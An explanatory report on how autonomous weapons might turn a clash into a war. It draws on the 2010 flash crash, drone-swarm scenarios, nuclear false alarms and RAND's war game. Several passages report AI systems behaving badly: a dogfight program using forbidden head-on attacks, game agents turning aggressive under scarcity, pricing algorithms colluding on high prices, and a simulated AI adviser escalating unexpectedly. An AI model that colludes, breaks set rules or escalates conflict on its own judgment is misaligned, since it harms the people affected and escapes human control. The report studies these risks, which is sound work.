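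The first buyers included high-speed trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They soon began to sell as well, largely to one another. According to the official report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second stretch but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the market's volume. The selling program set its pace by volume, so it sold faster, although the market had not yet absorbed its earlier sales.

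By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes, and buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. At that moment the exchange's computers stopped trading for five seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues explain in the final version of their paper that this safeguard takes effect when a chain of automatic sell orders is about to push the price beyond a set range. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then reopened with an auction, as it does at the start of each day. Prices steadied at once, and the E-mini rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes.

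The pause covered only the futures. Shares in some companies kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 investors made over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

A circuit breaker is a rule or device that halts automated activity when a limit is crossed. Altmann and Sauer write that circuit breakers set up by monitoring authorities stopped the crash, but the ones regulators had introduced for the whole stock market after the crash of 1987 did not trip, because the fall was too small. The futures exchange's own breaker did trip, but the pause was too short for anyone to work out what was happening. If it helped, it did so by keeping automatic orders from setting each other off while buyers' orders built up. Given the timing, it probably did help, but there is no way to test what would have happened without it.

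### What remains disputed about the crash

Sources disagree mostly about the role of high-speed traders. *Preventing a flash war*, an essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law that uses the crash to discuss military AI, states that investigators found these traders' algorithms to be the "primary drivers". This overstates the official findings, which start from the mutual fund's selling program. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-speed traders did not cause the crash but worsened it by rushing to trade ahead of slower participants just as buyers ran short.

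On the three days before the crash, high-speed traders accounted for about 34 per cent of the selling that filled waiting buy orders, but 55 per cent of the last 100 contracts sold before each drop in price. They behaved much the same way on 6 May. Kirilenko and colleagues found no real change in how these traders responded to prices as the market fell, whereas slower market makers did change their behaviour. If that is right, the fastest programs were working as they did on any other day, but the market could no longer absorb their trading.

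*The Flash Crash*, a paper by Menkveld and Yueshen, offers a different explanation. Traders normally buy a stock where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, which keeps prices in line across exchanges. Menkveld and Yueshen present evidence that these links broke down, so the large seller had to rely on whatever buyers were left in one place. INSEAD Knowledge reports their finding that the stocks whose prices first fell out of line were also the first to crash. On this account, the parts of the system were too poorly connected. If so, separating automated systems does not always make them safer.

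In 2015 the US Justice Department charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, to fool other people's programs. A CFTC official called his conduct "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance that contributed to the crash. Sarao later pleaded guilty to this kind of trading. But he had switched off his program a few minutes before prices reached their lowest point, and his orders alone seem unlikely to have caused the crash.

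These accounts differ over the main cause, but in all of them prices fell much further than any single participant's actions would explain. The argument about weapons depends on this point of agreement.

### Two swarms at close quarters

Altmann and Sauer imagine a severe political crisis in which two governments think war may break out, and each has sent a swarm of autonomous drones close to the other's. Whichever swarm is hit first may lose everything, so the software on both sides has to respond to signs of an attack in a fraction of a second, by dodging or shooting back. Then the software on one side mistakes a glint of sunlight for the flame of a rocket, or a drone malfunctions and swerves.

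Suppose two opposing swarms each have 100 drones, each drone checks for signs of attack once a second, and one check in a million gives a false alarm. Together the swarms make 720,000 checks an hour, so the chance of at least one false alarm within the hour is about 51 per cent. If the drones' errors were independent, requiring two drones to agree before either fires would make a shared false alarm extremely rare. But the errors often wouldn't be independent, because the drones run the same software and a glint that fools one drone's camera may well reach another's.

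The rules that the programmers chose determine what happens after the false alarm. If the drones shoot back, the other swarm is now under a real attack, and its reply seems to confirm the first swarm's false alarm. If they only dodge, they fire no shots, but Altmann and Sauer also count a sudden, unexpected move among the things that software might mistake for an attack. A swarm that dodges can therefore still trigger a swarm programmed to shoot.

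Trading programs have already reacted badly to false signals. INSEAD Knowledge mentions a flash crash in 2013, after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. During the Cold War, sunlight on clouds and a training tape loaded by accident caused false warnings of nuclear attack. Altmann and Sauer stress that people had time to check those warnings, because missiles take 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers take hours. Swarms a few hundred metres apart would leave no time for such checks.

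The scenario is plausible, but several conditions must hold at once. Both sides need autonomous weapons, and Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that the mechanism does not apply against an opponent without them. The governments also have to station their swarms close together during a crisis and give them permission to fire. A navy that worried about accidents could keep its drones further back or withdraw that permission, though it might lose the drones if the other side attacked.

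### How far the market comparison holds

Stock exchanges can halt trading because every trade passes through their computers. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, which supports similar circuit breakers for weapons, concedes that combat has no such central control. One side could still pause its own weapons, but it would have to do so while the other side's were firing.

Markets can also undo some of the damage. After the crash, the exchanges cancelled the roughly 20,000 trades made at the most extreme prices. Falling prices also attract bargain hunters, whose buying tends to end a crash, whereas nobody makes money by intervening in a fight between two swarms.

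Trading programs also interact far more than opposing weapons will. They trade against each other every day, and their owners can adjust them every evening. Even so, Scharre reports that a handful of circuit breakers trip on an average trading day, and that more than 1,000 tripped on one day in August 2015. Small runaways are evidently common even among programs that have interacted for years, although nearly all end without much harm.

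In other ways the comparison makes weapons look more dangerous than they are. Programs can keep changing a price indefinitely, but a single-use drone can attack only once. If an exchange starts with one shot and grows at the rate of the Amazon prices, a swarm of 100 such drones will run out after about 14 rounds. At one round a second, that is too fast for a supervisor to stop. But the two sides will have lost at most 200 drones between them, and whether the clash becomes a war will depend on how their governments react.

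### How fast a loop can run

A serious objection is that weapons also take time to arrive, so replacing a slow human decision with a fast one speeds up an exchange only if the decision was taking up most of the time. The table shows how long one reply takes, from detecting an attack to the arrival of the replying side's weapon, assuming that software decides in 1 second and a person in 30.

| Weapon and distance | Travel time | Total if software decides | Total if a person decides |
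|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile, 100 km at 280 m/s | 357 s | 358 s | 387 s |
| Attack drone, 1 km at 50 m/s | 20 s | 21 s | 50 s |
| Attack drone, 100 m at 50 m/s | 2 s | 3 s | 32 s |
| Command sent over a computer network | 0.1 s | 1.1 s | 30.1 s |

Removing the person shortens the missile exchange by about 7 per cent and the closest drone exchange by about 91 per cent. Two fleets 100 kilometres apart would therefore still have minutes between strikes, however good their software.

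The objection assumes, however, that each side waits to be hit. If a ship's software reacts to the other side's launch, it can fire within a second, while the first missile is still six minutes away. The other ship's software detects that launch and fires more. Both ships could empty their magazines before any missile hit. The flight time would then help only if someone could recall or destroy the missiles on the way. Distance therefore does not necessarily slow the launches, even though it delays the hits. The objection is strongest when the opposing forces cannot detect each other's launches.

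Electronic warfare may be the best existing example of a truly fast loop. A modern radar changes frequency when it detects jamming, and a modern jammer follows it, far faster than any operator could. These loops mostly produce noise. Cyber operations are a more obvious candidate, but most automated network defences only block attackers, which makes one of the two strengths in the feedback model zero.

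Beams from lasers and other directed-energy weapons reach their targets almost instantly, since light covers five kilometres in about 17 millionths of a second. But a laser usually has to stay on a drone for several seconds to burn through it, and that time sets the pace of the engagement. A laser can also keep firing for as long as it has power and cooling, which weakens the reassurance that limited ammunition offers. For now, armies use lasers mainly to shoot down drones, and destroying a drone prevents it from firing back.

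The last candidate is short-range combat, where Altmann and Sauer set their scenario. They mention in passing that some existing defences automatically aim at the source of incoming fire. The targets a weapon is allowed to shoot at can matter more than its speed. Two ships can face each other indefinitely without a loop if their guns shoot only at incoming missiles, because the guns do nothing to the launchers. If the guns shoot at whoever fired the missile, there is a loop as soon as both sides have them.

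### What simulations have tried

Little public research has tested whether opposing autonomous forces, built separately, would start shooting in a standoff. War games with human players or language models instead test how leaders or their advisers respond. The closest military experiment is probably a contest that DARPA held in August 2020, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s in dogfights. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced human pilot in all five rounds. It relied heavily on head-on gun attacks, which the US Air Force forbids in training because of the risk of collision. The contest showed that such programs may fight in ways that pilots do not expect, but it did not test whether they would start a fight, since the aircraft were already in combat when each round began.

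In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind had two learning programs gather apples in a simple computer game, where each could choose to hit the other with a beam that put it out of play for a while. The programs mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but learned to fire often when apples were scarce. Because the same software can be peaceful or aggressive depending on its surroundings, trials in calm conditions may not show how a weapon would behave in other conditions.

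Interacting programs can also learn restraint. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three other economists reported on simulated sellers whose programs learned to set prices by trial and error. Without any instruction to cooperate, the programs settled on high prices. If one undercut the other, its rival also cut prices, but both gradually returned to their earlier prices. In the feedback model, this is an exchange that dies out. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds against each other to learn this restraint, and two opposing swarms would have no such practice before they met in a crisis.

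## How a fast clash could grow into a war

If two swarms destroy each other over the open sea within a minute, the two states are not yet at war. Political scientists usually count fighting between states as a war only once it has caused about 1,000 deaths in battle, and this clash has killed nobody. It could become a war only if leaders send more forces or weapons already in action reach people. Leaders usually have minutes, hours or days to decide whether to send more forces, even if the clash itself took seconds.

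The more weapons that already have permission to fire, the more can happen before leaders take part. RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) raises the possibility that fighting at machine speed will outrun political decisions, leaving governments no time to exchange signals or look for a diplomatic way out. This is plausible if both sides have authorised large forces in advance. If they have authorised only a few patrol drones, the drones will soon be gone and the governments will have time to think, though they might still decide to fight.

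### Losses that leaders feel bound to answer

A government may feel it must respond to a loss, even if the other side did not intend it. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, expects this pressure to be weaker when the losses are machines, which "do not have grieving families". Leys contrasts the public outcry in the United States when Iran detained ten American sailors in January 2016 with the limited reaction when China seized a US Navy underwater drone that December.

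A more serious test came on 20 June 2019, when Iran shot down a US Navy surveillance drone worth more than $100 million near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved air strikes in reply but cancelled them, by his own account ten minutes before they were due, after hearing that they might kill 150 people. He thought that many deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft, and told reporters that a crew on board would have made "a big, big difference". The United States responded with sanctions and a cyberattack instead.

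Six months later, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States blamed an Iranian-backed militia and bombed it within two days. A week after the rocket attack, the United States killed Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most powerful general. Iran then fired ballistic missiles at bases that housed American troops, and both sides stopped there. The contrast fits Leys's argument, although the contractor's death followed months of other attacks and was probably not the only reason for the stronger response.

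Other incidents have stayed limited too, including some that killed hundreds of people.

| Incident | Deaths | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| China seizes a US underwater drone, 2016 | 0 | US protest; China returns the drone within days |
| India fires a cruise missile into Pakistan by accident, 2022 | 0 | Pakistani protest; India dismisses three officers |
| Russian fighter hits a US drone over the Black Sea, 2023 | 0 | US protest |
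| Soviet fighter shoots down a South Korean airliner, 1983 | 269 | Condemnation and sanctions |
| US warship *Vincennes* shoots down an Iranian airliner, 1988 | 290 | Iran sues; the US later pays compensation |
| Iran shoots down a Ukrainian airliner, 2020 | 176 | Iran denies it for three days, then admits it |

Deaths alone are evidently not enough to start a war. In the three airliner cases the victims were civilians, and the states that lost them were in a poor position to strike back. A clash is more likely to grow if it kills soldiers, if the public hears about it, and if the government has a military reply ready.

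These cases are only modest evidence that drone clashes are safe. The four incidents of 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2023 involved no human losses and ended peacefully, but even if one such incident in ten led to war, there would be a 66 per cent chance of four in a row ending peacefully. The sample is also biased, because a clash that grew into a war would be remembered as part of that war rather than as an incident. And each case involved a single drone or missile, so they are little guide to how a state would respond to losing a whole swarm.

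Drones have also been used in fighting that did widen. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir, India bombed sites in Pakistan, and both countries then sent large numbers of drones across the border. By the fourth day they were firing missiles at each other's air bases, and they agreed to a ceasefire that evening. The killings, not the drones, started the fighting, and leaders chose the main steps over several days, but using drones did not keep it small.

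Leys adds that governments may send drones on patrols they consider too risky for pilots, which could make crises more frequent but each one less dangerous. Suppose two rivals have five incidents a year with crewed aircraft, each with a 2 per cent chance of leading to war. If drones cut that chance to 0.5 per cent but quadruple the number of incidents, the risk of war stays at just under 10 per cent a year.

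Removing people can also weaken deterrence. American troops in South Korea deter an attack partly because their deaths would make it very hard for the United States to stay out of the war. Robot sentries would not have this effect, so South Korea might doubt that its ally would fight.

### Accidents that look like orders

In March 2022, India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan and took two days to admit it. Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons, did not fire back. But this was one missile with no live warhead, and the two countries were not in a crisis. An accident is more dangerous when the other side already expects an attack, and when it looks deliberate. Autonomous weapons could make accidents that look deliberate more common. If twenty launchers share a software fault and all fire at once, that looks much more like an ordered attack than one stray missile does.

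Leys suggests that autonomy could also help leaders out of a crisis, because they can blame a malfunction whether or not there was one: "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb." Something similar happened in 2019 after Iran shot down a US drone, although the excuse was human error rather than a malfunction. Trump suggested that a "loose and stupid" Iranian officer might have shot it down by mistake, even though Iran's Revolutionary Guards called the attack a clear message.

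Claiming that an incident was an accident helps leaders who want to avoid a war. The claim is less likely to persuade leaders who suspect an attack, because an attacker would make it too. Suppose a government thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that an incident was accidental. If the other side claims an accident after every real accident and after nine in ten deliberate attacks, hearing the claim raises that chance only to about 82 per cent.

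The owner could offer better evidence of an accident by grounding its other weapons or sharing the weapon's records. But the records may be at the bottom of the sea, and if they survive, a rival would learn from them how the weapon makes decisions. Horowitz also notes that it is hard to show that a software accident was an accident. He proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, under which states would share information about them in peacetime.

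An accident can also restart a war that leaders are trying to end. In one of Leys's scenarios, the United States sends autonomous submersibles to sink Chinese warships, and both countries then destroy each other's communication satellites. They agree to a ceasefire two weeks later, but a submersible that nobody can reach sinks a Chinese cruiser during the peace talks. China walks out, and the United States cannot promise that it won't happen again. RAND describes a related danger: one side reduces its attacks to signal restraint, and the other side's software treats the lull as an opportunity to advance. Both cases require weapons that keep fighting for a long time without new orders, which most of today's small drones cannot do because their batteries run out.

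### Using forces before losing them

In June 1967 Israel expected an Egyptian attack and struck first, destroying most of Egypt's air force on the ground within hours. Each side's aircraft were easy to destroy before take-off and very dangerous afterwards, so striking first gave a large advantage.

To put numbers on this incentive, suppose a state would lose 40 units in a war if it strikes first, 100 if its rival does, and nothing if there is peace. Striking first is then the better choice if the state thinks its rival is more than 40 per cent likely to attack. If a new weapon can disable most of the rival's forces at once, reducing the loss from striking first to 10, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. The rival can do the same calculation, and each side's fear gives the other more reason to expect an attack.

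RAND argues that deploying autonomous weapons in a crisis would create this kind of fear, because a state facing them might suffer a decisive blow with very little warning. Speed also leaves less time to find out whether an attack is really coming.

The incentive to strike first requires forces that are valuable, easy to destroy and able to do great damage if used first. Cheap drones mostly fail the first condition, since few governments would start a war to save a swarm they can replace in a month. Aircraft carriers, missile batteries and nuclear launchers are more worrying, but a state may be able to move or hide these forces instead of using them. The historical record is also fairly reassuring. The political scientist Dan Reiter looked for wars since 1816 that began mainly because one side feared an imminent attack, and in 1995 reported finding only three, including the 1967 Arab-Israeli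 war.

### Cheap swarms and surprise

Altmann and Sauer argue that swarms will also tempt states into planned surprise attacks. Swarms put no pilots at risk, can be cheap, and are hard to stop because they arrive from many directions at once. In 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 Perdix drones, which are small enough for fighter jets to release in flight. A drone of this size can carry only a few hundred grams, but that is enough to damage an antenna or kill a political leader. Altmann and Sauer concede that a low price alone doesn't make a weapon more likely to be used, and base their argument on all three features together.

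Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 supports part of this argument. Ukraine hid more than 100 small drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and launched them at bombers, some of which can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20. Even 20 is a large number for such cheap weapons to hit.

But Ukraine and Russia had already been fighting a full-scale war for three years, so the attack doesn't show that cheap drones would tempt a state to start one. A government at peace also has to consider retaliation. A surprise attack is most tempting if it would prevent an effective reply, and Russia still launched missiles at Ukrainian cities afterward. The attack also took Ukraine about a year and a half to plan. A war that began this way would be deliberate, and keeping a person in control of each drone would do little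 to prevent it.

### Sensors and command systems that nuclear forces share

Armed forces often use the same radars, satellites and communication links for conventional and nuclear operations. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls strikes on such systems "incidental attacks" when they are meant only to win a conventional battle but also weaken the enemy's control of its nuclear forces. These attacks could cause inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory.

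RAND imagines a war in the Baltic region around 2030. Russia has invaded, and NATO sends swarms to destroy air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic coast. NATO sees this as an ordinary step towards driving the invaders out. Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks, so its leaders may see the attack as preparation to disarm them and consider using nuclear weapons while they still can.

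An earlier article by Acton, *Escalation through Entanglement*, describes two more ways such attacks could lead to nuclear war. In a "misinterpreted warning", the victim wrongly concludes that the enemy is about to use nuclear weapons. A "damage-limitation window" arises when a state hopes to blunt a nuclear attack by destroying missiles before or after launch, but is losing the sensors it needs to do so. It may then feel that it has to act soon.

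Acton thinks the danger is growing because conventional weapons can reach more of these systems, the systems increasingly serve both nuclear and conventional purposes, and American, Russian and Chinese war plans all include attacks on them. New long-range conventional missiles could make this worse. In a conventional war, an enemy has little reason to blind an early-warning satellite unless it can detect these missiles as well as nuclear ones.

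Missiles such as China's DF-26 can cause the same confusion because they can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Acton told Ploughshares in *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* that American forces might hunt down nuclear-armed DF-26s, mistaking them for conventional ones.

An autonomous drone like the Harpy attacks radars whose signals match those in its library, but a signal doesn't show which commanders depend on the radar. People would have to identify early-warning radars beforehand and keep them off the target list.

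This risk has been partly tested at least once, in May 2024, when Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia. Russia did not use nuclear weapons, although its published policy already listed attacks that would disrupt its nuclear response as possible grounds for doing so. However, this was one radar among many, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to launch after the drones. The same attack by American drones, during a war between the United States and Russia, would be much more alarming. But it would come after conventional war had begun, so shared systems mainly explain how a war could become nuclear, and only rarely how a clash could become a war.

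### Deciding on nuclear use in advance

Leaders who fear losing a conventional war within hours, or dying in its first minutes, may change how they control their nuclear weapons before any war begins. Horowitz discusses two such changes, pre-delegation and launch on warning.

Under pre-delegation, a leader authorises military commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances, for example if they lose contact with the capital. President Eisenhower gave some American commanders this authority in the 1950s. Pre-delegation makes an attack on the leadership less useful to an enemy, but it increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war by mistake.

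Under launch on warning, a state fires its missiles when its sensors report an attack, before the enemy's warheads arrive. This protects missiles that might not survive the attack, but leaders have to trust the warning. Suppose a serious false alarm reaches them once every 10 years and a real attack would come once every 500. Then 50 out of every 51 alarms would be false. The Arms Control Association describes a false alarm in the United States in 1979, when computers reported 2,200 Soviet missiles on the way. President Carter's national security adviser was a minute from calling him to recommend retaliation when he learned that software for simulating an attack had somehow fed into the live system.

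Horowitz also gives a reason to doubt that faster conventional wars would push states into these arrangements. Their nuclear plans already allow for sudden defeat, because it is one of the main situations in which they might use the weapons. Some policy changes are still worrying. Acton wrote in 2019 that China seemed to be considering launching its missiles while under nuclear attack, though probably only during a crisis. Russia's nuclear policy has mentioned reliable data on a missile launch as possible grounds for nuclear use since 2020, according to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). In 2024 Russia widened this to include a massive launch of "air and space attack means", a phrase that could cover drones. Podvig cautions that Russia may have published these statements to keep its enemies uncertain, and that its actual procedures may not have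 changed much.

### The false alarm of 1983

Early on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was running the night shift at a bunker near Moscow that received signals from early-warning satellites. Tensions were high, with the United States about to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. The satellite system then reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more.

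According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, Petrov decided that the alarm was false because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for the flames of rockets.

Podvig's description of Soviet procedure casts doubt on the common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, and on Horowitz's statement that one "could have easily resulted" if Petrov had trusted the machine. Several higher command centres could have assessed the alarm before it reached the country's leaders. If the leaders had believed it, they would first have issued a preliminary command, which made it technically possible to send a launch order but did not order a launch. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions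 on Soviet territory, which a false alarm would not have produced.

The Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate, partly because its radars could not detect incoming missiles early enough to make launch on warning practical. Chatham House likewise describes the preliminary command as the step that Petrov may have prevented. That command could still have been dangerous if the Americans had noticed Soviet forces preparing to fire.

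Accounts of what Petrov did with the alert differ. The Arms Control Association reports that, by his own later account, he refused to pass it to Moscow, whereas Podvig writes that he reported it to the next command centre as false. Historians rely on memoirs and interviews because hardly any documents are available, and nobody can know what frightened leaders would have done. The computer did not use machine learning, so the episode is evidence about automated warning in general and not about modern AI.

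### Perimeter

The Soviet Perimeter system, often called the Dead Hand, came closer to automated retaliation. Blair (1993) described it as a doomsday machine that could launch thousands of warheads automatically if top Soviet commanders were dead or cut off. According to Blair, the Soviet Union tested it on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two missiles launched 40 minutes apart.

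Podvig describes Perimeter as less automatic. It used rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders directly to missile silos, in case an attack had destroyed the normal communication links. Leaders who suspected an attack could authorise a reserve command post to give the order. The post could give it only after it had detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff.

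It is not known how much freedom the officers at that post had. In the 1980s, Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode, which they would have switched on in a crisis after warning the enemy. Documents from the time indicate that the idea lacked support and that the system never operated this way. Horowitz notes that people still disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Like the satellite system, Perimeter did not use machine learning.

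Perimeter may even have made a hasty launch less likely. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* cites a *Wired* report in which two people familiar with the system said it was meant to restrain Soviet leaders in a crisis. Leaders who were sure that someone would retaliate after their deaths could wait to see whether an alarm was real. The argument makes sense, but it depends on the system never registering something else as a nuclear attack.

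*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated, AI-based response system because an enemy could destroy its command network before anyone could order retaliation.

### Why states might not automate nuclear decisions

Horowitz thinks that many warnings about AI and nuclear war assume unusually careless governments. Armed forces want their weapons to work, and they want control over the most destructive ones above all. Leaders also dislike giving up choices during a war. A warning system based on machine learning would have to learn mainly from simulations, since there are no records of real nuclear missile attacks, and officers have good reason to distrust it. (The United States and China have both said that humans should control nuclear weapons.)

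Automation might also give leaders more time to decide. If a missile will arrive in 15 minutes and software cuts detection and assessment from 5 minutes to 2, the leader has 13 minutes to decide instead of 10. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) suggested in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that automation could give leaders more time and reduce accidents if states used it well. The extra minutes help only if leaders use them to check the warning. That benefit disappears if they trust the software so much that they plan to launch sooner.

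Horowitz bases his argument mainly on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A state with missile submarines that no enemy can find doesn't need to launch within minutes, so it gains little from a risky automatic system. He therefore expects states that are confident they can retaliate to automate cautiously, and less confident states to take more risks. He presents this as a prediction, since there is almost no evidence yet about how armed forces will use AI in their nuclear systems.

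Even if every nuclear power were careful in this way, automated attacks and defences in a fast cyber clash could spread into computers that support nuclear command without either side intending it. The victim would find hostile software in its most sensitive network and might be unable to tell whether it was there by accident, to spy, or to prevent retaliation. During a crisis, its leaders could interpret the software as preparation for a nuclear strike.

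Malicious software has spread further than planned. In 2017 NotPetya, which Russian military hackers aimed at Ukraine, disabled computers at companies around the world within hours. Armed forces isolate their most important nuclear networks, which makes an accidental intrusion much less likely. But malicious software can still reach isolated networks, as Stuxnet did at Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably on a USB stick. Even after an intrusion, the machines would have created only a false impression, which leaders would still have time to question unless they had already adopted launch on warning.

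### Which states lack confidence

The United States, Britain and France always have missile submarines at sea and are the best examples of Horowitz's confident states. Russia is harder to place, because a large arsenal doesn't guarantee confidence. It has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals in the world, yet Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, report that its leaders worry about American missile defences and precision weapons. They interpret Russia's Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone meant to carry a huge nuclear warhead to the American coast, as a response to that worry. Horowitz, who calls the drone by its later name, Poseidon, accepts that Russia is a large exception to his claim that states will avoid uncrewed nuclear weapons.

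AI could make a state less confident that its hidden weapons are safe by helping an enemy find them. Johnson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warns that swarms might search for submarines and mobile missile launchers, and that a weaker state might consider using its weapons early if it merely believed the swarms could succeed. Geist and Lohn agree that perceptions matter, and suggest that a tracking system that nearly works could be more dangerous than one that works.

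An attacker that finds a mobile launcher has to hit it before it moves away. If a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a missile takes 30 minutes to reach it, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position, an area of more than 1,250 square kilometres. A drone already overhead that can strike within a minute reduces that area to about 1.4 square kilometres. The attacker would still have to destroy nearly every launcher. If there are 20 and each attack has a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of destroying them all is 12 per cent. Submarines are even harder to destroy, because drones have limited batteries and communicate poorly under water.

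A large force can still deter an attacker after heavy losses. Podvig cites a Soviet document suggesting that the armed forces expected only about 15 per cent of their mobile launchers to survive an attack, which would still leave enough to destroy 80 targets in the United States. The same percentage of a small force might be one or two launchers, and missile defences might stop their missiles.

Horowitz names North Korea and Pakistan as states that might therefore find automation more tempting. North Korea has already moved in this direction with a law, adopted in September 2022, that provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the country's nuclear command system. The law doesn't specify whether a machine would launch the strike or officers would act on orders given in advance, and it may be partly a bluff. South Korea's published defence plans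 include striking North Korean missiles first if an attack seems imminent, so both sides have announced circumstances in which they would have very little time to wait.

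## What war games and simulated crises have shown

Researchers use war games to study how governments would respond to a clash between opposing autonomous forces, because no real clash has yet tested this. In a war game, players make decisions for the sides in an imagined conflict. The players used to be people, often officers and officials, but in recent years some have been language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The games can help test whether a clash would grow into a war, because that depends partly on what leaders and their advisers decide.

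### RAND's game between autonomous forces

The best-known game appears in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report. Its lead author, Yuna Wong, explained in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the question was whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed if armed forces make decisions at machine speed. The game is set in a future where China dominates East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance its power. All four countries have AI and autonomous weapons.

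In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account of the war game, the United States began with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI system for advising commanders. This did little harm, because China had not modernised its carriers much. The United States and Japan then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which both Japan and China claim. They set their ships' missile defences to fire without human approval, and China only watched.

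China's AI next sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which bewildered the American side. When the blockade failed, China used submarines and drones to keep Japanese merchant ships in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines. After China shot down their uncrewed aircraft, they sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China fired missiles at both fleets, killing or injuring some of their crews, and the fleets withdrew. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers if play had continued.

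RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. Wong said that the machines escalated in ways that people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". This explanation fits the early losses, since China had left many battlefield decisions to AI, but it fits the later ones less well. Machines seem to have brought the two sides into a fight, but people probably made the decisions that led to the deaths. Japan and the United States sank the submarine after deciding that China's behaviour had become unacceptable, and nothing in the sequence of events suggests that they had only seconds to choose.

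RAND attributed the outcome to the opposite ways in which the two sides had combined people and machines. It argued that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines face the danger. Japan and the United States mostly fought this way, while China let AI make many of the decisions and put a crew in the submarine. But the safer arrangement put Japan and the United States at a disadvantage, because China decided when to escalate and they could only respond. A government drawing lessons from this game might well conclude that it should delegate more decisions to machines.

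Players also changed the autonomy settings of their weapons to signal resolve. A player who sets a fleet to fire by itself warns the rival that no nervous officer will hesitate. The signal has a weakness, since the rival cannot see the setting and has to trust the player's claim about it. Signaling this way also removes people from the decision just when tension is highest.

RAND calls the study exploratory, and it is based on one game. The same players might have fought even without autonomous weapons. People also had to decide how the imaginary weapons would behave, so the game could not reveal the kind of surprises that real software produces.

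### Are automated threats more believable?

Using autonomy to signal resolve is an old idea in nuclear strategy. The economist Thomas Schelling compared a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window should win, because the other driver knows that the first can no longer swerve. A nuclear threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal, but it may be easier to believe if a machine will carry it out regardless.

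In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) ran survey experiments on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Respondents imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO countries not to help Estonia in certain ways. Each read a randomly chosen version of the warning. One was vague, another explicitly threatened nuclear attack, and another explicitly threatened nuclear attack by an automated system.

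Explicit threats were more credible than vague ones and made people more willing to give in. Automating the threat added to this effect in all three samples, but the evidence was inconsistent. Members of the public, but not the politicians, also thought that automation made accidental nuclear use more likely. An automated threat increased public support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament, compared with a vague threat, so a state that won a crisis this way might face a better-armed opponent in the next one.

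The survey recorded what people said after reading a short description, and they had no reason to doubt that the automated system existed. A real government would have to convince its rival that the machine worked and that nobody would switch it off. Even so, the result adds a motive for delegation besides speed, because a state with hours to decide could still gain by appearing to have given up the decision. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that nuclear powers may be tempted to do this, and stress that they do not recommend it.

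### Controlled games with human players

Wong said that RAND's game became "a different game" once people had died. Lin-Greenberg (2019) had already tested that effect more carefully in *Game of Drones*. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each playing the same American planning staff. Every team learned that hostile forces had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an allied country. Four teams heard that it was a drone, and three heard that it had carried a crew of four, all of whom had died.

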